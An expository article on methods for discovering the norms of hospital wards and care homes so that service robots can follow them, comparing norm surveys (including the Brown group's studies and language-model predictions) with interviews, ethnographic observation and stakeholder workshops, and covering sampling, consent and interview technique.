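# Finding the norms of a workplace by interview, observation and workshop, compared with norm surveys

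## What a workplace norm is and what a survey of norms records

A workplace norm is a rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that the people of a workplace expect one another to follow. Nurses and care workers learn such norms on the job, but the developers of a robot that carries supplies on a hospital ward or serves drinks in a care home have to find out which norms hold there and put them into a form the robot can use. They usually use a norm survey, a standardized questionnaire in which many people answer the same questions about what a setting requires, allows or forbids. They can also interview people, observe them at work, or hold workshops with those the robot will affect.

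Suppose a delivery robot brings a tray of dressings to a patient's room, and the nurse who ordered them is talking with the patient. The robot could drive in and announce the delivery, leave the tray on the nearest surface, wait in the doorway, or come back later. What it should do depends on facts that aren't in the floor plan or the delivery order: whether people on this ward interrupt a nurse in conversation and for what, where clean dressings may be put, who may send the robot away, and whether the answers change when the patient is bleeding.

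In *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, published in April 2026, 30 nurses took turns playing nurse and care recipient with a robot that gave information and delivered items and beverages. They rated it well on usability and usefulness. These ratings measure acceptance. They indicate that nurses would probably use the robot, but not what it should do when it finds a nurse in the middle of a conversation.

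### The five parts of a norm

A good working definition comes from Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, the work of a group of psychologists and computer scientists at Brown University. They define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, on two conditions: enough members of the community demand of each other that they follow it, and enough of them do follow it. In symbols:

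N = (S, C, A, D_f, P)

- S is the community. On a ward this might be the nursing staff of one unit, or it might take in patients and relatives, who can hold different norms about the same bedside.
- C is the context. "In a patient's room" is one, but Malle and colleagues point out that a robot also has to tell apart its variants, such as entering while the patient is alone, while a doctor is there, or while a visitor is there.
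- A is the action: interrupting, knocking, setting down the tray.
- D_f is the deontic operator, which marks the action as prescribed or prohibited, together with its deontic force f, meaning how strongly people demand it. "Suggested" is weak and "required" is strong; on the other side, "discouraged" is weak and "forbidden" is strong. Staff might merely discourage loud conversation in the corridor at noon and forbid entering an isolation room without a gown.
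- P is prevalence, here the extent to which the community actually obeys. If everyone on the ward agrees that one knocks before entering and half of them do it, the force is high and the prevalence is middling.

Malle and colleagues put force on a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for what people merely permit, to +1 for the strongest prescription. The number matters most when norms conflict. Malle and colleagues suggest treating efficiency as another norm, with a mild force of 0.3, and having the robot choose the course that violates the norms least. In the dressings example, with invented values for the other norms, the ward might prohibit interrupting a conversation with a force of −0.6. Driving in would then be a violation of 0.6 and waiting a violation of 0.3, so the robot would wait. If the patient is bleeding, the prescription to deliver at once might have a force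 of 0.9, so the robot would go in. The calculation is easy, but it is hard to get numbers that are accurate for a particular ward.

Force and prevalence need separate measurement, because one doesn't fix the other. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, noted that when norms change, people sometimes go on demanding conduct that fewer and fewer of them practise. The reverse also happens: nearly everyone may follow a weak norm because following it pays. (The 2019 paper ran its force scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for "permitted", so its values don't carry over to the 2020 scale.)

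### What does not count as a norm

A norm is something people both do and expect of each other, while a preference can be widespread without anyone demanding it. In Malle and colleagues' examples, queueing at the counter is a norm and putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference. The same test works on a ward. If most nurses like to have dressings on the left side of the trolley, but none would reproach a colleague for putting them on the right, the robot has learned a preference. It may well have reason to respect that preference, but it should set it aside more readily than it would a norm.

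Habits are harder to tell from norms, since from the outside both look like many people doing the same thing. The 2019 paper gives the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is guided by a norm. One sign is that people queue in much the same way, while they eat in all sorts of ways. Another is that waiting is a burden to the person who waits and benefits the others. The strongest sign is that people scold anyone who cuts in. If ward staff all take the back corridor because it is shorter, that is a habit, and a robot that takes the front corridor breaks no norm.

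Values, such as dignity or loyalty, are ideals that many different actions can serve. A robot told to "respect the patient's dignity" needs a more specific norm to act on, such as "knock and wait for an answer before entering", which is one way a ward might express that value.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) follows a long tradition in separating norms, which people uphold by approval and disapproval, from formal laws. The written policy in a hospital manual is closer to law. By the definition above, a rule in the manual becomes a norm once staff follow it and hold each other to it. Developers still have to know about a rule that everyone ignores, even though it isn't a norm, because the hospital may be answerable for it.

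According to the 2019 paper, one reason not to rely on a robot to work out the norms by watching is that a prohibition leaves no trace while people comply with it. When the nurses don't interrupt, an observer sees nothing to show that a norm forbids it. Somebody has to ask, and a survey is the quickest way to ask many people.

### Two surveys with pictures

Malle and colleagues ran two such surveys. In the listing study they recruited 80 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The study used eight pictures: a library, a restaurant, a boardroom, a beach, a bathroom, a cave, a harvest and a jogging scene. Each worker saw four of them, one at a time, and had up to 60 seconds per picture to type as many actions as came to mind. Some workers typed what one is "supposed to do here", which yields prescriptions, and others what one is "not allowed to do here",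 which yields prohibitions. No worker answered both questions.

Two research assistants then merged answers that meant the same thing ("read", "read a book", "read books"), with more than 80% agreement. For each of the eight scenes, the researchers counted how many participants had written down each norm and kept the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions, giving 80 of each in total.

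Participants produced an average of 3.7 to 7.4 norms per scene, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. They agreed strongly on only a few norms. On average, 77% of them listed the most common prescription for a scene, while about a fifth or fewer listed the tenth most common. These percentages come from small groups. If Malle and colleagues spread the participants evenly, at most about 20 people answered each question for each scene (80 people times four scenes, divided by eight scenes and two questions), so three or four people listed each norm at the bottom of a top ten.

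Of the 80 top prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 top prohibitions (46%). People apparently know general prohibitions that fit many places, while what they are supposed to do depends heavily on where they are. This suggests that a list of duties drawn up for another kind of place will be mostly useless to a ward robot. But the scenes included places as different as a cave and a boardroom, so the 87.5% doesn't show how much duties vary between similar places. Two wards in the same hospital surely share far more norms, and a team moving a robot from one to the other would like to know how many more.

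In the second study, 100 people judged actions instead of listing them. They saw four of the scenes, each with 14 candidate actions, and pressed a Yes or No key to indicate whether each action was prescribed (or, for other participants, prohibited) in that scene. Seven of the actions were the top norms from the listing study for that scene, and the other seven were top norms from different scenes. The questions used "supposed" or "should" for prescriptions and "not allowed" or "forbidden" for prohibitions.

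People recognized the scene's own prescriptions almost unanimously, including those that few had thought of unprompted, and said yes to them much faster than to prescriptions borrowed from elsewhere. They recognized the scene's own prohibitions less reliably and more slowly, and distinguished them only weakly from imported ones.

Malle and colleagues conclude that the listing study gave very conservative estimates of how far people agree. That seems right, since a person can hold a norm without thinking of it within a minute. But answers given with the Yes key overstate agreement. Participants accepted prescriptions from other scenes half of the time, although nobody had ranked those norms highly for the scene in front of them. It is easy to say yes to an instruction that sounds reasonable, so a hospital that sent its staff a checklist of plausible rules for robots would probably get a lot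 of yeses, and shouldn't take all of them as norms of the ward.

The surveys also did not measure everything the definition requires. The definition takes prevalence to be the share of people who obey a norm. Malle and colleagues use the share who say that the norm applies as an index of prevalence, and neither study collected reports or observations of conduct. Participants also did not grade the force of the norms. In separate studies, the group found that people largely agree on how to rank words by force (for prohibitions, from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden"), and they propose using those words in later surveys.

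### Norm surveys up to 2026

Norm surveys have since grown much larger, mostly those about everyday life in general. Eriksson and colleagues questioned 25,422 people in 90 societies for their 2025 paper, covering 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used a US survey in which 555 people rated 37 behaviours in 15 situations, from 0 ("extremely inappropriate") to 9 ("extremely appropriate"), with about 40 ratings for each combination. The situations include a bar and a job interview, but no hospital or care home. These ratings also cover only one half of a norm. As *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) makes clear, they measure how people think one should behave, not how people regularly behave.

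Surveys about robots are smaller but closer to the problem of the dressings. Before the Brown studies came out, Li, Milani and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019), gave 301 American and 435 Chinese respondents 15 situations designed so that a household robot could not satisfy every norm at once. In one, the robot overhears that a dinner guest may be allergic to the dish, and can interrupt the conversation, tell the host discreetly, or do nothing. The researchers randomly varied the wording (slight or severe allergy, friends or family, host or robot serving), which made eight versions of that scene.

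For an emergency while the owner is in the bathroom, Americans rated "barge in" 5.35 out of 7 and "knock first" 4.32. Chinese respondents rated knocking slightly higher, at 4.79 against 4.56. Respondents overall were more willing to have the robot barge in for a fire than for a burst pipe. So a survey can detect an exception and measure its size, provided the people who write the questions have thought of it beforehand.

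A questionnaire can also collect reasons. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments*, showed 116 online workers nine sketched encounters with a self-driving golf cart in a place like an airport terminal, and asked them to explain their choice for some of these. When the cart got stuck behind a pedestrian, respondents in the pedestrian's role mostly chose to step aside to the right, most often to avoid disturbing people walking the other way. Respondents in the passenger's role thought the cart should stay behind. Their reasons included that this was the safest option (22 mentions) and that a cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way (11 mentions). The norms respondents gave for the same corridor depended on their role, and the same may be true of nurses and patients on a ward.

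Recent studies have moved closer to care settings. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) had people rate how acceptable a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a remotely operated robot would be in scenarios set in homes and hospitals. Respondents judged whether the agent should be there more than how it should behave. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting, so the norms took the form of lessons and corrections.

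People can share a norm and still be unsure what it requires a robot to do. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) reports a vote on which object a robot should pick when a stated norm applies. For one norm, 58.6% of 145 votes matched the choice the norm was meant to imply, and another 33.1% included that choice alongside others. Agreement was weaker for some norms, including the one that gives priority to cleaning up hazards. Agreement on how to apply "Don't interrupt unless it's urgent" would presumably be no stronger, because it depends on what counts as urgent.

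### Could a language model answer instead?

Researchers can also question a language model instead of respondents, which costs less. Strimling and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 predicted the average American rating more accurately than any of their 555 participants. For general manners, this may well make a new survey unnecessary. But the model made some large errors, such as predicting a rating of 2.73 out of 9 for reading in church, when the average was 6.43.

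The idea breaks down for differences between communities. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to estimate the ratings from all 90 societies. The spread of the models' estimates across societies was less than half as wide as the real one. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between .23 and .33. Prompts in the local language helped a little.

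Neither study tested a workplace, so applying their results to a ward is an inference. But people write far more about the manners of a country than about those of one internal medicine ward, and a model that blurs the differences between countries is unlikely to know how one ward differs from another. A model is better used to write a first draft. In *RobotEQ* (2026), a language model drafted a document of social norms for each robot role, with headings such as physical contact, privacy and dignity, and experts then revised it. A draft like that can give a team its first questions for the staff.

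### What surveys do well, and what they leave open

Norm surveys have several strengths. They reach many people, and since everyone gets the same question, a difference between two groups' answers is more likely to come from the groups than from how the question was asked. The answers can be counted, so a team can say how many people share a norm instead of relying on its most outspoken members. Researchers can change one word in a scenario and see how the answers change, as Li and colleagues did. They can also repeat the questions years later. Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with data from twenty years earlier and found that norms had become more permissive overall, though stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours. Respondents can also name prohibitions, which an observer would rarely notice.

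The biggest gap in the Brown surveys concerns S, the community in the definition. S should be the people the robot will work among, but the respondents were online workers looking at pictures of places where, as far as anyone knows, they had never worked. This hardly matters for a library or a beach, because most people have been to one and know how to behave there. But outsiders can only guess at the norms of a medication room, and if many of them guess alike, the survey will show high consensus.

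Reasons are missing too, and a robot needs them to handle cases that nobody listed. Perhaps the nurse shouldn't be interrupted because she is counting tablets, in which case the robot can speak once she finishes. Or perhaps the patient has just heard a diagnosis, in which case the robot should probably come back in an hour. The rule "do not interrupt" doesn't distinguish these cases. Golchoubian and colleagues did collect reasons, but people typed them into a form, so nobody could ask a follow-up question.

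Malle and colleagues acknowledge the problem of exceptions with a ward example of their own. A robot may start with the norm "be quiet" in a patient's room and later have to learn to answer the patient's questions and to announce itself when it brings medication. The listing study had no way to record such exceptions or the order of actions. Knocking, entering and speaking make sense only in that order, which a list of separate actions doesn't show.

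The Brown group anticipates these points. They write that for a nurse-assistant robot one would also consult nursing training materials and hospital manuals, and interview various stakeholders. They want the surveys to supply a "Starting Norm Base", a first set of norms that people then correct as the robot proposes actions and gets feedback. *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* (August 2026) makes a similar criticism of the scales that researchers use to measure nurses' attitudes to robots. It describes them as useful for measuring acceptance but as offering little insight into how nurses make sense of a robot in their daily practice.

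### Interview, observation and workshop

A semi-structured interview is a conversation with prepared topics in which the interviewer may follow up on any answer. If a nurse says that the robot should never interrupt, the interviewer can ask about the last time she was glad somebody interrupted her. The answers come from members of the community itself, but an interviewer usually talks with one person at a time and so reaches far fewer of them than a survey does.

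Ethnographic observation means watching people at work in their own setting over time and keeping written field notes. It is called participant observation when the observer also does some of the work. Mutlu and Forlizzi used an ethnographic design to study a robot that fetched and delivered goods in a hospital. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a 2023 review, reports that they found clear differences between an obstetrics unit and an acute internal medicine ward, where staff hardly tolerated the robot and felt that its interruptions disturbed the daily routine. The two units were in the same hospital and used the same kind of robot, but the work around it differed.

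A stakeholder workshop is a structured meeting in which the people affected by a robot work out together what it should and should not do. It is most similar to a focus group, which is a moderated group discussion. *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (2022) used focus groups in which nurses discussed a care robot and, at the end, named up to three points that mattered most to them. Safety came up ten times, the effort of using the robot eight times, and personal privacy once. In a workshop, nurses, patients and relatives have to go beyond ranking their concerns and agree on what the robot with the dressings should do at the door.

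## Choosing the units, the situations and the people

A team that wants to know where a robot may set down a tray of dressings has to decide, before it talks to anyone, which wards to study, which situations to ask about, and whom to ask. It will probably miss the norms of any ward, situation or group it leaves out. For example, careful interviews with the day shift won't reveal the norms of the night shift.

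### From tasks to situations

Nobody could collect all the norms of a ward, but a study for a robot needs only those that bear on the robot's planned tasks. For a robot that carries laundry, it doesn't matter how junior doctors address a consultant. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* groups the 39 systems it reviews into six fields: patient data and information, help with everyday activities, fetching and bringing, communication at a distance, monitoring and navigation, and complex assistance. Norms may differ even within one field. Fetching and bringing covers meals and drinks, medication, deliveries meant to reduce contact with infectious patients, and deliveries for individual users. A ward might let a robot hand a patient a glass of water but insist that a nurse hand over the tablets.

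To turn a task into a list of situations, somebody has to follow its route and write down every point where the robot meets people. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, studied such a route in the basement of a Danish hospital, which had installed robots in 2016 to spare its kitchen staff from hauling heavy carts of cutlery. The kitchen staff brought a cart down by lift and left it for the robot. The robot towed it along narrow hallways shared with patients, clinicians, cyclists and porters on trucks, then left it at a drop-off point for a member of the kitchen staff to collect. The list for this task includes a handover at each end, meetings with people on foot and on wheels, junctions, and obstacles such as a box left on the floor. A robot that couldn't get around an obstacle waited, and could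 run out of power.

Some of these situations had no norm yet. The hospital had divided its hallways into one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for heavy traffic such as the porters' trucks. Nobody had assigned the robots to either lane, so staff couldn't tell where they belonged. The hospital later marked robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots often drove down the middle of the hallway anyway. A team that finds a case like this should write down "no norm" and save the case for the workshop, instead of pressing people until they make up a norm.

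Staff can help to draw up the list. In *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) observed and interviewed caregivers in a senior living community in the American Midwest. One caregiver dictated a timetable for an imagined robot, which would check for laundry at 1:30, look for personal care products that are running low at 2:00, look in on the residents at 3:00 and set the table at 4:00. She later added that caregivers must be able to interrupt this timetable, for instance when six calls are waiting and someone has just fallen. The field notes supplied situations that a task plan would be unlikely to include: a caregiver knocks and has to listen hard for a quiet answer, oxygen tubes run across a resident's floor, or a resident who wants something stares at the caregiver instead of asking. The list should therefore stay open while the fieldwork goes on.

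### Why a hospital is too large a unit

*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) gives a good reason not to treat a hospital as one workplace. This ethnographic study of a delivery robot compared a hospital's medical units with its post-partum units, which care for women who have just given birth.

The units responded to the robot very differently, and Mutlu and Forlizzi trace this to their patients, who shaped each unit's workflow, goals, social dynamics and use of space. Staff on the medical units disliked the interruptions and thought the robot's benefits too small for the trouble it caused them, and traffic and clutter in its path led to breakdowns. Staff on the post-partum units made the robot part of both their work and their social life.

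*A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010), a short summary of the research, adds that oncology workers often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room. The robot kept to fixed hours and needed somebody to load linen into its tray, so if nobody was there, the job didn't get done. In the post-natal unit, a maintenance worker had no patients to transport and was always there to load it. Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?* reports that one post-natal worker called the robot "my buddy", whereas oncology staff found it extremely annoying.

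The study covered one robot in one hospital, and the units differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered. The findings also concern how staff received the robot rather than the norms they hold, though tolerance for interruptions comes close to being a norm. In Malle and colleagues' terms, the medical units presumably attached more force to "do not interrupt". A developer who averaged the two kinds of unit would get a robot that interrupted too much for one and was needlessly cautious for the other. The manufacturer, Aethon, used the results to improve the robot, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010).

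The Danish fieldwork also supports this. Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, extended it from the Sønderborg basement to two more sites. The Sønderborg robots were kept to the basement, partly for fear that they would cause frustration and errors elsewhere. In Aabenraa, a hospital of the same organisation, eight robots took the lifts up to the back rooms of the wards. At Odense University Hospital, two robots carried blood samples through wide public corridors, where a small boy ran after one of them and a woman drove a wheelchair into it. A norm about giving way to porters' trucks would be of little use in those corridors.

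Sometimes even a building is too large a unit. The community Stegner and Mutlu studied had 60 assisted-living apartments, whose residents need help at all hours, and 85 independent-living apartments, whose residents need little. In assisted living, caregivers kept breaking off tasks to answer calls, and residents often had to wait. In independent living, caregivers worked to a schedule, and a resident might be upset if they came five minutes late. A robot that brought the laundry twenty minutes late would probably offend residents in independent living but go unnoticed in assisted living.

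Yet caregivers from both settings described much the same robot when the researchers asked what they wanted. Stegner and Mutlu suggest that this was either because none of the caregivers had experience with such robots or because the tasks they needed help with were similar. A team that had asked only about the robot could easily have concluded that the two settings were alike. A team has to ask about the work and watch it to find the boundaries between units.

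Other researchers have found that even what people want differs between kinds of facility. In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), a co-design project across three healthcare sites, the emergency department group wanted robots for urgent deliveries, while the idea of a storage robot was strongest at a long-term rehabilitation facility, where it became part of patients' daily routines. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) concludes that logistics results from one hospital don't transfer directly to another unless the workflow and resources are comparable.

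Still, not every ward needs its own study. ChristianaCare's *Charting nurse led innovation* describes a pilot in which a US health system deployed three robots across more than 80 inpatient units, too many for a team to observe. A sensible compromise is to study two or three units that differ as much as possible in the things Mutlu and Forlizzi found to matter, such as how often emergencies interrupt work, how crowded the corridors are, and whether somebody is free to receive a delivery. Norms that hold at both extremes probably hold in between, and a short survey can check that. Where norms differ between the extremes, the robot will need different rules for different wards.

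Shifts need to be chosen with the same care. Stegner and Mutlu list eight observation sessions, all on day or "pm" shifts, although caregivers are on duty overnight in the assisted-living section. If a robot is meant to work at night, there will be fewer staff around, the residents will be asleep, and the norms will very likely be different.

### Whom to hear

A team that interviews only the people a robot is meant to help can miss the norms of others who work around it. In Sønderborg, the robots were meant to help the kitchen staff, who could have told a team about lost time and unreliable deliveries. Eight of the 16 people Tornbjerg and Kanstrup interviewed did some of the robots' tasks themselves because they didn't trust the robots to finish them. The porters gained nothing from the robots and had to queue behind them in the narrow hallways, and some porters sabotaged them. Frustrated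 workers switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. A team that left out the porters would miss their norm about who gives way to whom, and one of the reasons the kitchen staff couldn't rely on the robots.

Managers know what the hospital's policies require and what the robot is for, and they can change both, but they are poor sources on what happens in the corridor. The Sønderborg kitchen staff had voted at a New Year's party to name the robots Prop and Berta. The kitchen managers told Tornbjerg Eriksen that the names made people trust the robots and treat them kindly, yet people poured food into these same robots.

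Aides, the care assistants who wash, dress and feed people, know things that aren't written down. One caregiver told Stegner and Mutlu that the medical record doesn't mention which blankets a resident likes or the order in which they go on the bed. Most of that is preference, but aides also know norms, such as asking before doing even what has to be done and telling the resident what comes next. A research team that leaves out nurses will misjudge what counts as urgent and whose request takes priority. If it leaves out physicians, it won't learn who may send a robot out of the room during an examination, and nurses and physicians may well disagree about that. Cleaners know when a floor is wet and which doors people prop open, but they are easy to forget because they often work after the researchers have gone home.

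Researchers should include patients and residents, because the robot enters their rooms. Stegner and Mutlu acknowledge that they did not interview residents, relatives or staff outside caregiving, and this affects the results. Under one of their guidelines, the robot should check a resident's request, such as one for candy, with a caregiver before carrying it out. Caregivers have good reasons for this, since some residents have diabetes or can't swallow safely. But a resident in independent living might ask why she needs permission for a sweet in her own home. The data should include both views before anybody writes the rule. A study of a robotic lifting device in care homes, which Stegner and Mutlu discuss, likewise recommends looking at resident, caregiver and robot together.

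Developers have considered relatives least. In the review of assistive robots, relatives make up 8% of the intended users, compared with 48% for people in need of care and 34% for caregivers. Yet relatives sit by the bed and let people in. In a smart-home trial of an earlier robot called Hector, which Stegner and Mutlu cite, family members wanted to set up and control the robot themselves. Staff and residents may not agree that relatives should have that right, and the team will only find out by asking all three groups.

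Some people who affect the robot are never at the bedside. ChristianaCare's project team included pharmacy, IT and facilities staff alongside nurses. Patients and relatives are not on the list of team members, though it ends with "others", which could include them.

How researchers recruit also determines which roles they hear from. Tornbjerg Eriksen used convenience sampling, approaching people she met while following the robots, and snowball sampling, in which each participant refers her to the next. Both methods suit a newcomer to a large building, but they favour people who are near the robots and on good terms with one another. Kitchen managers gave her access at Sønderborg, and 16 of the 26 interviews there were with kitchen staff. In Odense she spoke with 18 laboratory technologists, one cleaner and one technical manager. These samples suit a study of staff who work with the robots,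 but a team looking for a ward's norms should set a minimum number of interviewees for each role in advance. At this stage, the exact minimum matters less than including every role.

### Access, consent and trust

An institutional review board, the committee that checks research on people at American institutions, approved Stegner and Mutlu's methods. They worked with seven caregivers, whom they paid a flat $20 to be observed and $40 an hour for interviews. Staff turnover and outbreaks during the COVID-19 pandemic kept the number low. Because caregivers worked in residents' private rooms, the researchers also asked each resident for permission to observe. If a resident declined, the researcher waited outside the room.

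This is a good procedure, but the residents who turn an observer away may be the ones with the strictest norms about strangers in their rooms, and the notes will then make the place look more permissive than it is. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (2024) reports a series of trials with older patients in which some people refused to interact as soon as they met the robot, for reasons that ranged from unease about its size to ethical concerns. Such refusals are lost sessions for a usability trial, but a team looking for norms should want to hear from these people, and could offer them a conversation with no robot in the room.

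Consent is hardest where a resident has dementia. Research ethics rules in many countries let a legally authorised representative, often a relative, consent for someone who can't, but usually expect researchers to stop if the person objects. Some residents in Stegner and Mutlu's study had memory problems or were confused, and the paper describes no separate procedure for them. Asking at every visit helps, because a resident who agreed one day may not recognise the observer the next. A daughter can consent to an observer in her mother's room, but the team still has to learn how her mother feels about a robot coming in, largely from the mother's own reactions and from aides who know how she shows unease.

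To protect residents' privacy, Stegner and Mutlu took only field notes during observations and recorded audio and video in the interviews. In the Danish corridors, Tornbjerg Eriksen could film and photograph the robots and blur people's faces afterwards. Notes are less precise than recordings, because an observer can't go back to check how many seconds the caregiver waited after knocking, a number a robot would need.

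Staff can also be afraid to speak openly to a researcher whom a manager has introduced. In Odense, the technical manager who had built the robots' cabinets introduced Tornbjerg Eriksen to the staff. One worker told her that the robots kept stopping and sometimes blocked each other, but begged her not to tell the manager, because he thought the robots were fantastic. Tornbjerg Eriksen didn't consider her association with him a problem, since she thought the staff clearly trusted him. She may have been right, but anyone too wary to criticise his robots in front of her would have said nothing, and the data would not show that they had held back.

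He also lent her a lab coat, so that she could walk around without being questioned and "look like a doctor". Wearing it may do little harm in a public corridor, but wearing it in a resident's room would undermine the consent the team had worked to get.

Leaving out people's names does not fully protect them. The thesis names the hospitals and lists a single cleaner among the participants in Odense, so colleagues could probably guess who "a cleaner" was. A team that works for the employer or the robot's manufacturer will find it harder to win trust than a doctoral student did. Before the first visit, it should agree with the management in writing that raw notes stay with the researchers and that managers will see the norms without learning who reported them. Staff also need to know what the team will do if it sees someone break a rule, which is probably to keep quiet unless somebody is in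 danger.

### A plan for one robot

The table is an illustration set in an invented care home, where an invented robot brings drinks and clean laundry to a general wing and a dementia wing.

| Situation | Where and when | Whom to hear | Opening question | Access and recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot offers drinks in the lounge | Both wings, afternoon | Residents, aides, kitchen staff, the nurse who knows who needs thickened liquids | Who may take a drink without asking staff? | Tell everyone in the lounge; notes only |
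| Robot brings a drink to a resident's room | General wing, morning and evening | Residents, aides, visiting relatives | How long do you wait after knocking? | Resident's permission at each visit; observer waits outside if refused |
| Robot brings a drink to a resident who rarely speaks | Dementia wing, morning and evening | The resident as far as possible, aides, relatives, nurse | How does she show that she wants someone to leave? | Representative's consent, and the resident's own agreement each time; notes only |
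| Robot meets a resident with a walking frame | Corridors, before meals | Residents, aides, cleaners, porter | Who gives way, and on which side? | Sketches and counts; no faces |
| Robot arrives with laundry while an aide is washing a resident | Both wings, early morning | Aides, including temporary staff; residents | Who may come in, and for what? | Interviews only; no observation |
| Resident asks for something her diet forbids | Both wings, any time | Resident, nurse, physician, relatives, manager | Who decides, and who tells her? | Separate interviews; manager sees no names |
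| Robot stands in the way during an emergency call | Both wings, night | Night aides, nurse on duty, physician on call | Who may order it away, and where should it wait? | Interview after the shift; leave out details that identify the resident |

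## Interviewing staff, residents and relatives

The plan for the invented care home gives one opening question for each situation, which usually gets a short answer. If the interviewer asks an aide how long she waits after knocking, she may say "a few seconds". The robot's developers also need to know whether she waits longer for a resident who is hard of hearing, what she does when nobody answers, and whether a colleague would mind if she walked straight in. She knows all this but is unlikely to volunteer it, so the interviewer has to ask.

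### What to listen for

Aid organisations have a lot of practice at interviewing people about norms, because they try to change harmful customs and first have to find out which norms sustain them. CARE's *Social Norms Data Use Tool* (2020) lists five things to ask about: what a person thinks others do, what she thinks they expect of her, how they would react if she did otherwise, how much that reaction would affect her, and when it would be all right to break the norm. In Malle and colleagues' terms, her account of what others do is an insider's estimate of prevalence, the reactions are evidence of force, and the circumstances that excuse a breach are part of the context.

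Plan International's *Practical solutions to a complex problem* (2021) has a similar list but adds "What I believe I should do", which is an attitude. An aide may believe she should sit with every resident for five minutes, while knowing that nobody on the wing does it or expects it. Questions about "you" tend to bring out attitudes, so the interviewer should keep returning to what people on this wing do and what they would say to someone who didn't do it.

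### From the shift to a single occasion

A good way to begin is "Take me through yesterday's shift, from when you came in." Staff asked about a typical shift may describe what the manual says, whereas an account of yesterday will probably include departures from routine, such as a missing colleague or a late lunch. The interviewer keeps the list of planned situations at hand and asks for more detail when the account reaches one of them. For example, if a staff member mentions taking the laundry up, the interviewer can ask, "Who was in the room? What did you do at the door? Would the others have done the same?"

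The next step is to ask about one occasion when somebody broke a norm: "When did someone last come into a room when they shouldn't have?" People rarely notice a prohibition until someone breaks it. The questionnaire in *Neural architecture of social punishment*, a study of how people react to queue-jumpers, is a useful model for the follow-up questions. Participants recalled a recent breach of a norm and reported how they knew the person who broke it, how many people were present, whether the breach seemed intentional, and how it affected them and the others. They also rated how willing they were to use each of seven responses and, separately, reported which ones they had used.

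An interviewer should also ask separately about people's willingness to object and how they actually responded. Suppose a consultant walked in while an aide was washing a resident, and nobody said anything. The norm may be weak, or staff may not reprimand consultants. Asking "What would you have said to a student?" helps to distinguish the two. The interviewer can also ask directly how strong the norm is, using the graded words that the Brown group proposed for surveys: "Is that frowned upon here, or forbidden?"

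The interviewer then asks about excuses: "What would have made it all right?" It is worth repeating the question until the interviewee runs out of answers, and then changing a detail, for example by asking "What if the resident had been asleep?" or "What if it had been the daughter?"

The interviewer also has to ask why people accept or object to a practice, since the reason may be a norm about something else. *Theory and practice of social norms interventions* gives an example from parts of West Africa, where a norm about which girls people considered respectable sustained female genital cutting. On a ward, nurses might object to a robot handing out tablets because they expect whoever signs for a tablet to have watched the patient swallow it. In that case the robot could still bring the tablets to the nurse.

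The interviewer should bring up the robot only at this point, because if it comes up earlier, the conversation is likely to drift to breakdowns and jobs. The interviewer can first ask, "Suppose a delivery robot had done the same thing. Would people have minded as much?" and then, "Is there anything you'd let a colleague do there that you wouldn't let a robot do?" Staff may forgive a robot for something that would be rude in a person, or they may allow it less than they would a colleague because it can't tell that a family is crying.

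### What a follow-up adds

Suppose a nurse answers Yes to the survey item "A robot should not enter while a nurse is talking with a patient", then says in an interview that nobody should walk in on that. The interviewer asks who last did, and the nurse says it was the pharmacist, on Tuesday, with a question that could have waited. The interviewer then asks whether anyone has ever been right to interrupt. The nurse describes a colleague with a dangerous blood result who put her head round the door, asked for a word outside, and left. When the interviewer asks why the colleague didn't say what it was, the nurse explains that the patient would have heard another patient's result.

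The survey recorded one prohibition. The interview added an exception for urgent results, an accepted way of interrupting, and a second prohibition, on talking about one patient in front of another. The second prohibition matters for a robot that announces its deliveries aloud, and a questionnaire about entering rooms would probably have missed it.

### Residents and relatives

Residents have a reason to be careful in interviews, because they may be criticising the person who will wash them tomorrow. A vignette, a short invented story about someone else, can make it easier for them to speak openly. An interviewer might say: "Mrs Holm is getting dressed, and an aide comes in with the tea without knocking. What would Mrs Holm do? What should the aide have done?" *Measuring young adolescent perceptions of relationships* also separates what others would do from what they should do, and notes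 that respondents feel less pressure to give a respectable answer when they don't have to describe their own conduct. In *Gendered Social Norms Change in Water Governance Structures Through Community Facilitation*, an evaluation in Tanzania, facilitators read such stories to groups of 6 to 12 people for this reason.

A vignette, like a survey item, covers only what its writers thought of, so interviewers should ask open questions first. Even a vignette may be too much for a resident with memory problems, who will probably give a better answer to a question about something in front of her, such as "Is it all right if I put this here?"

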